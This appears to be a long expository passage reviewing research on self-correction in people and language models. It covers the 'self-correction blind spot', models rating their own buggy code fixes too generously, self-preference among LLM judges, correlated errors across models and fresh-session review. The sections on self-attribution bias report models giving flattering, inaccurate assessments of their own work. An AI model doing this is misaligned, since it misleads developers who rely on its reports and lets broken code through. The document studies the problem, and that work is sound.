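In *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016) ran such a test by tricking their participants. In the first of two experiments, 237 people solved five short logic problems, choosing one of five answers to each and writing an argument for it. They then saw each problem again, with a reminder of their own answer and a different answer with an argument for it, supposedly from another participant. They could keep their answer or switch.

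For one problem, the screen presented the participant's own answer and argument as someone else's, and credited her with an answer she hadn't given. That answer was the right one if she had been wrong, and the most common wrong one if she had been right.

When Trouche and colleagues later described the swap, 53 percent of the participants said they had noticed it. The main analysis excludes these people. Of the rest, 56 percent rejected their own argument. In the second experiment, with 174 people, 46 percent noticed the swap, and 58 percent of the rest rejected their own argument.

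| | First experiment | Second experiment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rejected their own argument for a wrong answer | 66% | 69% |
| Rejected their own argument for a right answer | 41% | 43% |

The second experiment tested whether people simply do better when they see a problem a second time. Participants first gave a quick answer to each problem, then saw it again, wrote their argument and could change their answer. Among those who later missed the swap, 24 percent changed a right answer at this point and 20 percent changed a wrong one, so a second look while arguing for their own answer didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. They could do so only when they later saw their own argument presented as someone else's.

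The participants also became stricter about good arguments. In the first experiment, they rejected 66 percent of the arguments for their wrong answers (the hit rate) and 41 percent of the arguments for their right ones (the false-alarm rate). Rejecting an argument meant keeping the other answer, which was right whenever the participant's own had been wrong. At those rates, the swap raises accuracy only for a group that was originally right less than about 62 percent of the time. These participants gained because they had been right 41 percent of the time. For a group that had been right 80 percent of the time, the swap would fix 13 of every 100 answers and spoil 33.

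Because of the swap, participants who believed that the argument was someone else's also believed that they disagreed with its conclusion. Trouche and colleagues note that people tend to check any argument superficially, even a stranger's, if they agree with its conclusion. Participants might therefore have been lenient because they agreed with the conclusion rather than because the argument was their own. A study could separate these explanations by showing people their own argument and attributing it to a stranger who had given the same answer.

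Rejecting a bad argument doesn't prove that someone found its flaw, either. Participants who had answered wrongly now saw the right answer presented as their own, and may have recognised it as right without working out what was wrong with their original argument.

Participants who had answered correctly were more likely to notice the swap, so those who missed it were also weaker reasoners on average. Discover's *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, an article about the study, offers the sceptical reading that some participants weren't paying much attention to the problems or to their own answers. Inattention could explain why they missed the swap and stuck with whatever answer the screen showed, but it doesn't easily explain why they rejected wrong arguments more often than right ones.

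### The same error in the user's turn and the model's

Experimenters don't have to trick a language model in this way, because they can label any text as the model's or the user's. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) uses this to measure the self-correction blind spot, a model's tendency to leave an error uncorrected in its own turn when it would correct the same error in the user's.

In one example, Tsui gave a model the question "What is the answer of 1 + 1?" and the wrong answer "3" in two ways. When Tsui put the wrong answer in the model's turn as a prefill and let the model continue, it simply ended its turn. When the wrong answer followed the question in the user's message, the model explained in a new turn that the answer was 2.

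A model that corrects the error in the user's turn must know enough to correct it, so ignorance can't explain why it fails to do so in its own turn. Tsui's formula compares how often the model reaches the right final answer in the two versions:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's turn / accuracy with the error in the user's turn)

On grade-school mathematics problems, Llama-3.1-8B reached the right answer 65.2 percent of the time when the error was in the user's turn and 1.9 percent of the time when it was in its own. Its blind spot was 1 − 0.019/0.652, or 0.971. A value of 0 would mean the model did equally well in both cases, and a negative value would mean it did better with the error in its own turn.

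Tsui tested 14 open models that don't write out extended reasoning before they answer. Tsui gave them 286 trivial questions (such as which letter comes after A), 1,313 grade-school problems with errors that GPT-4.1 had inserted, and 448 harder problems with errors that language models had made. The average blind spot was 64.5 percent. The table shows the models' average accuracy, including on a third version in which Tsui added the word "Wait" after the error in the model's turn.

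| Problems | Error in the model's turn | Error in the user's turn | Error in the model's turn, then "Wait" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trivial | 50% | 91% | 96% |
| Grade-school | 18% | 88% | 80% |
| Harder | 20% | 62% | 50% |

The models varied widely. Llama 4 Scout still got 98 percent of the trivial questions right when the error was in its own turn, while Qwen3-14B got less than 1 percent. Tsui also tested two closed models that allow prefills and found blind spots of 52.5 percent for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.

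Moving the error changes both who seems to have made it and where the model starts writing. When the error is in the user's message, the model begins a new turn and naturally responds to what the user wrote. After an error in its own turn, the model is continuing an answer that already looks complete, and may be most likely to stop. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate these two differences, and therefore attributes the effect to conversational role instead of authorship.

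*The Self-Correction Illusion* tested the effect of role independently. Every version of the test left a wrong claim in the model's reasoning and asked the model to audit it. Some versions also repeated the claim, word for word, in a user's message, a tool's response or a block of stored memory. In 10 of 12 combinations of model and task, the most effective of these led models to explicitly reject the claim 23 to 93 percentage points more often than when it appeared only in their reasoning. Each combination had only 30 problems, but most of the differences were far too large to be due to chance.

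Repeating the claim also made it more prominent, so the role label wasn't the only change. A further test on one model put the repeated claim in brackets or similar marks without attributing it to anyone. Marking the claim this way produced part of the increase, and the role label added the rest.

The models also often worked out the right answer without mentioning the wrong claim. Relabelling therefore mainly affected whether they pointed out the error, and did little to improve their final answers. Someone relying on the written reasoning would still want the error flagged, but a model that doesn't mention a wrong step hasn't necessarily been misled by it. Tsui counted correct final answers, so those results don't have this ambiguity.

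### Why a model continues past an error

Tsui traces the blind spot to the examples used to train models to answer questions. He counted words that often begin a correction, such as "wait", "no", "but" and "however", in several public collections of these examples. In the five ordinary collections, at least half of the examples contained no such word, and about 95 percent contained at most one. Actual corrections must be even rarer, since "but" and "however" have many other uses. In two collections written by reasoning models, the typical example contained 30 of these words in one collection and 170 in the other.

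People who write example answers usually hand in the finished version, without the false starts. A student who had learned mathematics only from the solutions at the back of a textbook would never have seen someone abandon an attempt halfway and start again. The training data for a model trained on polished answers rarely includes a wrong statement followed by a correction within the model's own turn, though it includes plenty of text in which one speaker corrects another.

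If the models lack only this habit, a small prompt should get them to correct themselves. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3 percent on average, without any training. "But" and "However" also helped, but less. The added word keeps the model from ending its turn and makes a correction a likely continuation.

However, every answer in the benchmark was wrong, so Tsui's figures give no harm rate for adding "Wait" to right answers.

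Tsui also tried to teach the habit directly. He trained Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples of written-out reasoning from a reasoning model, which reduced its blind spot by 76.0 percent. On the grade-school problems, its accuracy when the error was in its own turn rose from 2 to 36 percent. More than 98 percent of the training examples weren't about mathematics, so the model probably learned to reconsider what it had written rather than learning new arithmetic.

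After training, the model's blind spot on grade-school problems fell from 0.97 to 0.35, though a little of this improvement comes from the way the blind spot is calculated. The model's accuracy when the error was in the user's turn fell from 65 to 56 percent, which also lowers the ratio. Had that accuracy stayed the same, the blind spot would have fallen to 0.44, which is still a large drop. Examples of correction can therefore remove much of the blind spot. This fits Tsui's claim that a lack of such examples caused it, though a remedy can work without reversing the original cause.

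### Changing the role inside the model

Tsui next looked for the effect of role in the models' hidden states. He recorded the hidden states at the last token of each error, once with the error in the model's turn and once with it in the user's. He calls the average difference between the two versions the conversational-role direction.

He then left the error in the model's turn and subtracted this pattern from the hidden states as the model processed it. This pushed them towards what they would have been if the user had made the error. For comparison, he tried a random pattern of the same size and the reverse of the original pattern. The table shows accuracy on the grade-school problems at moderate strength.

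| | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Error in the model's turn | 2% | 19% |
| Same, with a random pattern | 2% | 19% |
| Same, with the reversed pattern | 0% | 16% |
| Same, shifted towards the user's role | 26% | 31% |
| Error in the user's turn | 65% | 90% |

The shift made both models correct more errors and the random pattern didn't, so how a model represents role influences whether it corrects itself. But the shift closed only about 38 percent of the gap between the two roles for Llama and 18 percent for Qwen. A pattern taken from the grade-school problems also worked on the other two sets, except for Qwen on the trivial questions, where it had little blind spot to remove.

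Pushing harder raised Qwen's accuracy on the grade-school problems to 61 percent but lowered Llama's accuracy on the trivial questions from 49 to 27 percent. At this strength, Llama sometimes wrote the marker that opens a new model turn before correcting the error, as though its own text had become a user's message.

"Wait" barely moved the hidden states along this direction, even though it improved accuracy more than the moderate shift did. A model can therefore start correcting itself in at least two ways, by treating the text as someone else's or by reaching a word that usually comes before a recheck. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (Petrova and Vejsiu, 2026) offers a mathematical theory of the blind spot, but its main proof assumes what needs explaining, that a model can't detect an error whose effects grow as the model writes.

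Reasoning models had little or no blind spot in Tsui's tests, and some had a negative one. Qwen3-14B allows a comparison within a single model because users can turn its extended reasoning on or off. When the error was in its own turn, its average accuracy across the three sets was 12 percent with reasoning off, 84 percent with reasoning on, and 87 percent with reasoning off and "Wait" added. But a small version of Llama trained on 600,000 examples from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 still had a blind spot of 0.49 on the trivial questions.

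### How many of a model's own errors role can explain

All of these results concern errors that someone else put in the model's turn. Tsui also collected errors that three small models made themselves and left uncorrected. The blind-spot formula is useless for these errors because accuracy in the model's own turn is zero by definition, so the formula gives 1 however few errors the model can correct elsewhere. Tsui instead moved each error to the user's turn and counted how many the model corrected.

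| Model | Type of error | Errors | Corrected in the user's turn |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2-7B | Mathematics | 198 | 6.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Mathematics | 172 | 6.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Mathematics | 274 | 9.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Mathematics, second source | 138 | 4.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Factual | 76 | 5.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Factual | 130 | 10.8% |

After the change of role, the models corrected only 4.3 to 10.8 percent of their own errors. Leaving out the mathematics problems from olympiad-level collections raises that share only to between 10 and 13 percent.

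This is very different from the 65 percent of injected errors that Llama-3.1-8B overcame when they appeared in the user's turn of a grade-school problem. Harder problems probably explain part of the gap. On Tsui's harder set, where the errors came from other language models, Llama overcame only 18 percent of those in the user's turn. But we should expect a gap even on equally hard problems, because a model is less likely to be able to work out the right answer to a step it got wrong itself. If it calculates 6 × 17 as 112, it will probably accept 112 from a user too.

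Tsui treats these percentages as a lower limit on the share of its errors that a model had the knowledge to catch. The model may also have had the knowledge to catch some of the errors it left uncorrected, since changing the role is only one way to get it to use that knowledge. But some of the corrections in the table may come from solving the problem again rather than from noticing the error.

The 64.5 percent therefore measures how strongly the role label affects a model that could correct the error, not how often models overlook their own errors because of the label. For these three models and these problems, the label could account for at most about one in ten uncorrected errors, unless larger effects were hidden among the errors the models failed to correct in either role. Tsui didn't run this test on larger models, which know more and might correct a larger share of errors.

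### Rating one's own code

A model can also be lenient when someone asks it outright to check its work. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, had models fix real bugs reported in software projects and then rate how likely each fix was to be correct. Each project had tests, so the experimenters knew which fixes worked. They chose bugs that a weaker model had failed to fix so that there would be enough errors to find.

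The model rated the fix in three settings. In a fresh context, the fix appeared in a user's message, with no sign of who had written it. In the same-turn setting, the model wrote the fix and rated it in one response. In the previous-turn setting, the fix appeared in the model's earlier turn, and the user then asked for a rating.

Khullar and colleagues compared the ratings using AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen working fix gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen broken one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

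| Where the model rated its own fix | AUROC | Pairs ranked wrongly, out of 100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fresh context | 0.99 | 1 |
| Same turn | 0.89 | 11 |
| Previous turn | 0.92 | 8 |

GPT-5's AUROC dropped because it raised its ratings of its own broken fixes more than those of its working ones, which brought the two groups' ratings closer together. Adding two points to every rating wouldn't have changed the AUROC, because the order would have stayed the same. With these ratings, a developer who accepts every fix above a certain score would let through more broken code.

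The effect also depended on the model rating its own fix. When models rated another model's fixes in the same two formats, AUROC stayed at 0.99, which rules out less demanding questions as the explanation. A developer who tests a model's checking on a fixed set of other models' code could therefore overestimate how well it will check its own.

The practical remedy is to ask for the rating in a fresh context, as Khullar and colleagues did for their baseline. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) suggests that reviewing work in a fresh session should also remove the blind spot, but doesn't measure this directly.

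Models seem less biased when someone else has already found the error and offers a correction. Guey and Bougault (2026), in *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, had four mid-range models write drafts that broke a simple instruction, such as using only capital letters or avoiding commas. A program confirmed that each draft broke the instruction and that a small edit would fix it. The model that wrote the draft then decided, in the same conversation, whether to accept the edit. A different model made the same decision in a new conversation, without knowing who had written the draft.

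Across 85 drafts, the models that wrote them rejected 15.3 percent of the good edits, and other models rejected 20.4 percent. The 95 percent interval for the difference runs from 12.9 points fewer rejections by the writers to 2.7 points more, so the difference could be chance, but the writers are unlikely to be much more resistant to correction than other models. When the writers rejected an edit, they nearly always cited a fault in it. One objected that adding a required name would break a limerick's rhyme scheme.

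The comparison is imperfect because the outside models differed in strictness, with rejection rates from 9 to 44 percent depending on whose drafts they were judging. A lenient author could look normal beside a strict outsider. Still, the result fits the pattern that finding an error is harder than fixing it. These models didn't have to find the errors, and they weren't noticeably less willing to accept a correction when they had written the draft themselves.

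### Why reasoning helps in one test and not the other

Reasoning models have little or no blind spot in Tsui's benchmark, but reasoning doesn't reliably keep models from overrating their own work. When Khullar and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 rate the security risks of code it had written, allowing it to reason longer before the rating had no consistent effect on its bias.

The two tests may measure different failures. In Tsui's benchmark, nobody asks the model to check anything, so it has to interrupt itself, for example by writing "Wait". Training on long written-out reasoning teaches it to do that. In the code tests, the user asks for a rating, so the model always starts a check, but it then rates the code too generously. The habit of interrupting itself doesn't correct that.

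The errors also come from different sources. Tsui's models were given errors that somebody else had planted, which a reasoning model has no particular reason to defend. Khullar and colleagues' models judged code they had written themselves, and the bias largely vanished when they judged other models' code. Whatever led a model to write a faulty line may also lead it to justify that line. Trouche and colleagues' participants similarly argued for their quick answers and failed to weed out the wrong ones. If models do the same, further reasoning could produce a longer justification as easily as a correction.

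This explanation is a guess, since the tests also differ in their tasks, models and measures. Khullar and colleagues varied the amount of reasoning for only one model, and they report that its bias did weaken in some cases as the reasoning grew longer. They suggest this happened because the added reasoning made the code look less like something the model had just written.

Crossing the two designs could test the explanation. Reasoning models would receive both their own errors and planted ones, and with each kind would either continue without instructions or rate the work. If reasoning mainly helps models start a check, it should make the most difference when nobody asks for one. If it mainly helps with other people's errors, it should make the most difference on the planted ones, whether or not anyone asks for a check.

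### Telling a model who wrote the work

Experimenters can also change only who they say wrote the work. Khullar and colleagues did this by showing models the same insecure code in a fresh context. They told the model that it had written the code, told it that another model had, or didn't mention an author. A model's average risk ratings usually differed by no more than half a point on a 10-point scale across these versions. The ratings changed far more when the model had actually written the code earlier in the conversation.

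Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, found that a label does matter. They had ten models choose 20 story elements, such as one-sentence descriptions of a character or an event, from a list of 200. The models then rated one another's choices for qualities such as originality and coherence. Since the elements were already written, a judge couldn't recognise its own choices by their wording.

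Each judge rated some of its own selections and some by other models that it had previously scored about the same. The prompt attributed some to the judge ("your own selection") and others to "another language model", sometimes falsely. On a 7-point scale, judges gave an average of 0.43 points more to selections labelled as their own. The true author made no difference, as selections labelled as the judge's own averaged 4.92 when the label was true and 4.91 when it was false.

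Six of the ten judges gave work higher scores when it was labelled as their own, and lower scores when it was labelled as another model's, than when it was unlabelled. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only raised their scores for work labelled as their own, while GPT-5.5 only lowered its scores for work labelled as another model's. Llama 4 Maverick lowered its scores for both, but less for work labelled as its own.

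These results conflict less than they seem. On a scale from 1 to 7, a difference of 0.43 points is about 7 percent of the range, and half a point out of ten is 5 percent. Khullar and colleagues could have found a label effect nearly as large and still called it small compared with the effect of real authorship. When Chae and colleagues repeated their test with research proposals, the label raised overall scores by only 0.2 points on a 10-point scale. It slightly lowered feasibility scores, so the label doesn't simply make a judge more lenient.

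The kind of work probably matters too. No test can show how original a set of story elements is, so a label can sway the score more easily. Chae and colleagues say they don't know whether the effect would appear on tasks with verifiable answers.

Naming which model wrote each answer had the opposite effect in a medical test. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 questions from practising doctors, then had each model rank all eight answers without knowing who had written them. On average, models ranked their own answers 1.22 positions higher than the other seven judges did.

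Ansari and colleagues then showed the judges the authors' names for 200 of the questions. On those questions, the preference fell by about 8 percent, from 1.24 positions to 1.15. The drop across all judges combined was unlikely to be due to chance, but after correcting for the number of comparisons, only Claude Opus 5 showed a clear change individually.

Several differences could explain why labels changed the scores in opposite directions. "Your own selection" clearly identifies the author, while a model's name does so only if the judge knows which model it is. A judge might also rank a well-known rival higher because of its reputation. Ansari and colleagues' judges saw all eight names side by side, which could make favouring one's own answer more conspicuous. The experiment didn't test these possibilities separately.

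Most of the preference remained when the judges saw no names, so they must have been responding to something in the answers, perhaps style, predictability, or a shared idea of what a good answer includes. Chae and colleagues used ready-written story elements, which left no style to prefer. That would explain why they found no clear preference for a judge's own unlabelled choices after accounting for the quality of the choices and the strictness of the judges.

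Doctors hadn't finished reviewing the medical answers, so nobody could say whether the authors or the outside judges had ranked them more accurately. A small pilot by Guey and Bougault comes closer to testing whether a draft's stated authorship affects how models treat real errors, because its drafts had confirmed faults. Models accepted 44.3 percent of the good edits when told the draft was their own and 43.5 percent when told another model had written it. With only 35 edits to 11 drafts, the pilot could have missed a moderate effect.

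## Checking with the same knowledge that produced the error

Even a strict checker can miss an error. The physician who believed that 5 milligrams was the right dose would approve her prescription however strictly she read it. A colleague who had learned the same wrong dose would approve it too, even though he had no stake in the prescription and had never seen it before.

If a writer misses an error because she goes easy on her own work, almost any stranger should be better at finding it. But when she misses it because she believes something false, only someone who doesn't share that belief should do better.

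### Wrong diagnoses in emergencies

In 1984, David Woods studied how operators handled simulated control-room emergencies. According to Blavier and colleagues, the operators easily detected their own slips, but only outsiders identified wrong diagnoses. *Behind Human Error* (Woods, Johannesen and colleagues, 1994) describes a later review of several studies of simulated and real emergencies at nuclear power plants. In those studies too, corrections to a wrong assessment of the plant came mainly from other crew members who brought a fresh point of view.

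These crew members presumably had much the same training as the people they corrected, so they didn't necessarily know more about reactors, but they hadn't settled on the wrong diagnosis. Woods and colleagues call this kind of error fixation. People form a reasonable first assessment from partial evidence, then fail to revise it as new evidence comes in. Unlike an ignorant person, a fixated person had cues that could have changed her mind. A newcomer can break a fixation but can't supply a fact that neither person has learned.

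Woods and colleagues describe a heart operation in which a physician started a pump to give the patient a drug that lowers blood pressure. A closed valve blocked the tube, so the pump sounded an alarm, and the physician opened the valve. Because of how the pump was assembled, the drug now poured through freely. The pump detected flow by counting drops, and a continuous stream has no drops, so the pump signalled again that nothing was flowing. The patient's blood pressure was falling by then. The physician switched the pump off, but the drug kept flowing.

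While searching for the cause of the low pressure, the team checked the pump and ruled it out because it was off. Another look at the display would have led them to the same conclusion. They noticed the nearly empty bag only when they went to hang a different drug beside it. Meanwhile, they had treated the low pressure correctly, and the patient suffered no lasting harm.

People can find many of their own errors if the task gives them enough feedback. In a 1987 experiment by Rizzo and others, which Alexander summarises, 16 people solved problems using a database and detected 1,097 of their 1,277 errors. In one version of the task, they missed 18 percent of the mistakes they made while working out how to solve an unfamiliar problem, and 16 percent of slips and lapses. In the other version, they missed 32 percent of these mistakes but only 5 percent of slips and lapses. In both versions, they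 most often found these mistakes by becoming suspicious when the database returned something they didn't expect.

### What a second check adds

Airlines and other risky industries rely on several layers of checking. If a pilot misses her own error, the other pilot, the crew of another aircraft or an air traffic controller may catch it. Alexander notes that an accident then requires several independent failures at once. The layers offer much less protection if the failures aren't independent.

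Suppose that each of two checks misses an error with probability m. If the misses are independent, both checks miss it with probability m². If the checks tend to miss the same errors, their misses have a correlation r, which is 0 when they are unrelated and 1 when the checks always miss the same errors. Then

probability that both miss = m² + r·m(1 − m)

The second term comes from the definition of correlation. If each check is scored 1 for a miss and 0 for a catch, each score has a variance of m(1 − m). The correlation is the probability of a double miss minus m², divided by that variance. Solving for the probability of a double miss gives the formula.

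If each check misses 40 percent of errors, two independent checks both miss 16 percent. If their misses have a correlation of 0.6, they both miss 0.16 + 0.6 × 0.24, or 30.4 percent. The second check then catches only 24 percent of the errors the first one missed, compared with 60 percent when the checks are independent.

Further checks may add almost nothing. Suppose the correlation exists because all the checkers lack the knowledge to catch certain errors and miss the others only by chance. To match the figures above, about 29 percent of errors would have to be impossible for any checker to catch, and each check would miss 16 percent of the rest.

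| Number of checks | Missed by all, if independent | Missed by all, with shared ignorance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 16% | 30% |
| 3 | 6% | 29% |
| 5 | 1% | 29% |

Checkers who know different things can still miss the same error. In the hospital Barker studied in 1962, nurses worked from medication cards and, according to Alexander, made no further comparison with the physician's original order. If someone copied a dose wrongly onto a card, any number of nurses could check the doses they gave against it without finding the error.

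### What a fresh session can remove

A model checks its work using the knowledge in its weights and the information in the conversation. The weights are numbers set during training, and they are the same in every session. Suppose a model wrongly concludes early in a long chat that a company's working week runs from Sunday to Thursday, then writes a scheduling program based on that. In a fresh session that contains only the program, the model may question the dates. But if it learned a wrong formula in training, it will use the same formula in the fresh session.

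The right remedy therefore depends on why the model missed the error.

| Reason for the miss | Same model, fresh session | Different model | Test or outside source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chance oversight | Helps | Helps | Helps |
| Leniency toward its own work | Helps | Helps | Helps if the result is hard to explain away |
| Wrong conclusion earlier in the conversation | Helps unless the work leads to the same conclusion again | Helps unless the work leads to the same conclusion again | Helps if it contradicts the conclusion |
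| False belief or missing fact from training | Rarely helps | Helps if the other model knows better | Helps if it covers the point |

Earlier results suggest that both leniency and ignorance matter, depending on the model and the task. Tsui's small models corrected only 4.3 to 10.8 percent of their own errors even when the errors appeared in the user's turn, as expected if they mostly lacked the necessary knowledge. But GPT-5 could tell its working code fixes from its broken ones in a fresh context, so ignorance can't explain why it rated them less accurately in the original conversation.

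Ignorance may also explain some of a model's apparent favouritism towards its own work. If a model misunderstands a requirement when it writes a program, it could easily misunderstand it again when it judges the program, and so miss more failures in its own programs than in other models'. But ignorance alone wouldn't explain why Pombal and colleagues' judges missed more failures only in programs they recognised as their own, unless those programs are also the ones with a model's most typical errors.

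### An experiment with fresh sessions

*Cross-Context Review*, first released in March 2026 and since revised, compared reviews in the session that produced the work with reviews in a fresh session. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a total of 30 programs, technical documents and presentation scripts in Korean. Five errors were then planted in each, 150 in all. One error made a program count Saturdays as business days.

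The same model reviewed each piece in four ways: once in the original session, a second time in that session with the first review visible, in a fresh session with only the work, and in a fresh session with the work and the original instructions.

The experiment scored each review on precision, the share of reported problems that matched a planted error, and recall, the share of planted errors that the review found. F1 combines the two:

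F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The table gives averages across the 30 pieces. The p-values, adjusted for the number of comparisons, are for the difference between each F1 and that of the fresh session given only the work.

| Review | Precision | Recall | F1 | p |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fresh session, work only | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% | |
| Original session, one review | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% | 0.26 |
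| Fresh session, with instructions | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% | 0.057 |
| Original session, second review | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% | 0.004 |

The fresh session clearly beat only the repeated review. Its lead over a single review in the original session was small enough to be due to chance, and the single review found slightly more of the planted errors.

The first version of the paper claimed a clear advantage over both, but it relied on the first of three runs, the only one in which the fresh session scored highest. The revision also excludes one run of the single review in the original session, because 92 percent of the descriptions of its findings appeared word for word in the script that wrote the results file and so may not have been the model's real output. Including that run, which had a low F1 of 19.4 percent, would have made the fresh session's lead over a single review statistically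 significant (p = 0.043). The raw output is missing for the other runs too, so nobody can fully verify them either.

Language also complicates the comparison, because the model wrote its reviews in Korean in the original session and in English in the fresh ones. It may reason better in English, but the scoring program compared keywords with a Korean list of the errors, so it could have missed some matches in the English reviews.

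The result for the second review also doesn't show how much a fresh review adds to an earlier one, because the model in the fresh session reviewed the work only once and never saw an earlier review. To calculate that, or to estimate r in the formula for two checks, we would need to know which errors each review missed, and *Cross-Context Review* doesn't track individual errors from the first review to the second.

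Seeing the instructions didn't help the model, even with omissions, where instructions might be expected to help most. Reviewers who had them found 13 percent of the planted omissions, compared with 19 percent for reviewers who saw only the work. Instructions might matter more when the work answers the wrong question, but the planted errors weren't designed to test that.

This experiment provides little evidence about shared ignorance, because Claude Opus 4.6 also produced the planted errors. A model that deliberately changes a correct line into a wrong one can usually identify the correct one. But even in a fresh session, Opus 4.6 found only 27 percent of the errors. It may not have searched thoroughly, or the scoring program may have failed to match correct findings to the planted errors. Leniency and ignorance don't explain most of the misses.

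### Asking a different model

A second model can catch an error caused by the first model's false beliefs only if it doesn't share them. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. On a four-option question, two models choosing at random among the wrong answers would agree only a third of the time.

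Models that shared a developer or an architecture made more similar errors. Larger and more accurate models also had highly correlated errors, even when they came from different developers. These errors were made in answering questions, not in checking answers, but a model is likely to accept another model's wrong answer if it would have given the same one.

A second model can be useful even if it is a worse checker. When two checks have different miss rates, m₁ and m₂, the formula becomes

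probability that both miss = m₁m₂ + r·√[m₁(1 − m₁)·m₂(1 − m₂)]

Suppose a model misses 40 percent of errors, and its misses in two separate checks have a correlation of 0.6. Together, the two checks miss 30.4 percent of errors. If a weaker model that misses 60 percent of errors does the second check instead, but the correlation is only 0.2, the two checks together miss 28.8 percent.

Two checkers with different blind spots also raise different false alarms, so together they flag more right answers than two similar checkers would. Suppose each wrongly flags 20 percent of right answers, and a flag from either one leads to a rewrite. Together they flag about 26 percent of right answers if their false alarms have a correlation of 0.6, and 36 percent if their false alarms are independent. When most of the work is already right, the harm from these extra false alarms could outweigh the benefit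 of catching more errors.

*QED* (An, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes mathematical proofs. In the earliest attempts, the same model wrote a proof in one call and checked it in another. The checker couldn't see how the model had arrived at the proof, but it still often approved proofs with subtle flaws. An and colleagues attribute this to the writer and the checker having the same reasoning tendencies. They don't report how often it happened or whether another model would have caught the same flaws.

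The finished version of QED, the system built by An and colleagues, can use Claude, GPT and Gemini models side by side, both to write proofs and to check them, because each model has its own blind spots and one may solve a problem that another can't. However, QED succeeded on five of the 18 research projects it attempted, and each success used models from a single company. An and colleagues removed several other parts of the system to see what went wrong without them, but they didn't test the effect of using several models.

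Checking by the same model also worked better than those early attempts suggest. Across all 18 projects, GPT-5.5 checked 214 proofs it had written and accepted 17, and mathematicians in the relevant fields agreed with all 17 acceptances. Because 17 is a small sample, the true share of flawed proofs among those it accepts could still be as high as about 16 percent. A checker can also avoid accepting flawed proofs by rejecting nearly everything, and these figures don't show how many good proofs GPT-5.5 rejected.

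Even so, if a model always had the same blind spots when checking proofs as when writing them, it should have passed some flawed ones. The newer checker may do better because its job is more specific. It first compares what the proof establishes with the original problem, word by word, since a proof can be valid for an easier problem than the one set. It also looks up every cited theorem in its source to confirm that the proof states it correctly. It goes through the argument step by step only after these two checks.

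### Tests and outside sources

Looking up a citation gives the model information it may not have had when it wrote the proof. When An and colleagues removed the citation check, one proof relied on a theorem that appeared only in unpublished research notes. They also found that strong models often invented theorems or misquoted real ones. A checker that relies on memory is unlikely to catch these errors, because an invented theorem can look as plausible as a real one.

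The drafting of *Cross-Context Review* is a small example of the same problem. A fresh session reviewed the paper's first draft and found 15 errors, including numbers in the abstract that contradicted the tables. It could find those by comparing one part of the draft with another. But it missed invented or incorrect author names in 7 of the paper's 15 references. A later session found them when instructed to focus on the references.

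Another error remained even after that review. The first released version credited Tsui with finding that the self-correction blind spot rose from 45.2 to 79.2 percent as tasks became more complex, but Tsui's paper contains no such figures. The error was found only during the revision, when every citation was compared with its source.

*Early Discoveries of Algorithm II* (Kulkarni, 2026) describes Algorithmist, an AI system that designs algorithms and proves that they work. Some of its agents act as researchers, while others review specific matters such as the correctness of proofs or the novelty of results. Different instructions change what each reviewer looks for but don't give it knowledge that the underlying model lacks. Kulkarni warns that panels of AI reviewers, like human peer review, improve proofs without guaranteeing that they are correct. Tests can also reveal errors that a checker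 wouldn't find by rereading.

Readers can check one of Algorithmist's findings without trusting its reviewers. The system found a flaw in a published proof that an algorithm protects people's privacy. It constructed a counterexample with only three items, then ran an established privacy test on the algorithm's code and found that the code didn't give the promised protection. A sceptic can work through the three items by hand, without relying on the knowledge of the model that proposed them.

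## Error signals that are not reported

A checker who lacks the knowledge to recognise an error needs outside help. But people sometimes correct an error, or slow down after making one, and still report that they did nothing wrong. If something similar happens in language models, a model that marks its own wrong answer as correct may still have computed some sign that the answer was wrong.

### Correcting an error without noticing it

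In the 1960s, the psychologist Patrick Rabbitt studied people who had to press one of several keys as quickly as possible in response to a signal. After pressing a wrong key, they were faster to press the right one than to press a separate key to report the error. People may correct an error before they are aware of it, or the right key may have been easier to press because they had practised it throughout the task and may already have been preparing to press it.

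These people did notice their errors. People in such tasks can reliably signal an error within a fraction of a second, according to *Error Awareness Can Occur in the Absence of an Error‐Related Negativity* (Dumsky, Maier and colleagues, 2025). To find corrections without awareness, researchers needed a task in which people often fail to notice their errors.

In one such task, people must look away from a spot that suddenly appears. Their eyes tend to jump towards it by reflex, which counts as an error. *Error Awareness and Salience Processing in the Oddball Task* describes an experiment in which people made this error in 27.5 percent of trials and noticed about half of the errors. They immediately corrected 93.1 percent of the errors they didn't notice, compared with 63.5 percent of those they noticed.

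Some errors may have gone unnoticed because they were corrected quickly. A person is more likely to notice that she looked the wrong way if her eyes stay there. She also may not need to detect the error to correct it. If the brain plans a deliberate eye movement according to where the eyes should end up, the "correction" could be the movement she originally intended, made late.

### An early brain signal and a later one

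Scalp electrodes provide more direct evidence. About 50 to 80 milliseconds after a wrong response, they pick up a sharp negative change in voltage called the error-related negativity. A slower positive change, called the error positivity, follows about 200 to 500 milliseconds after the response.

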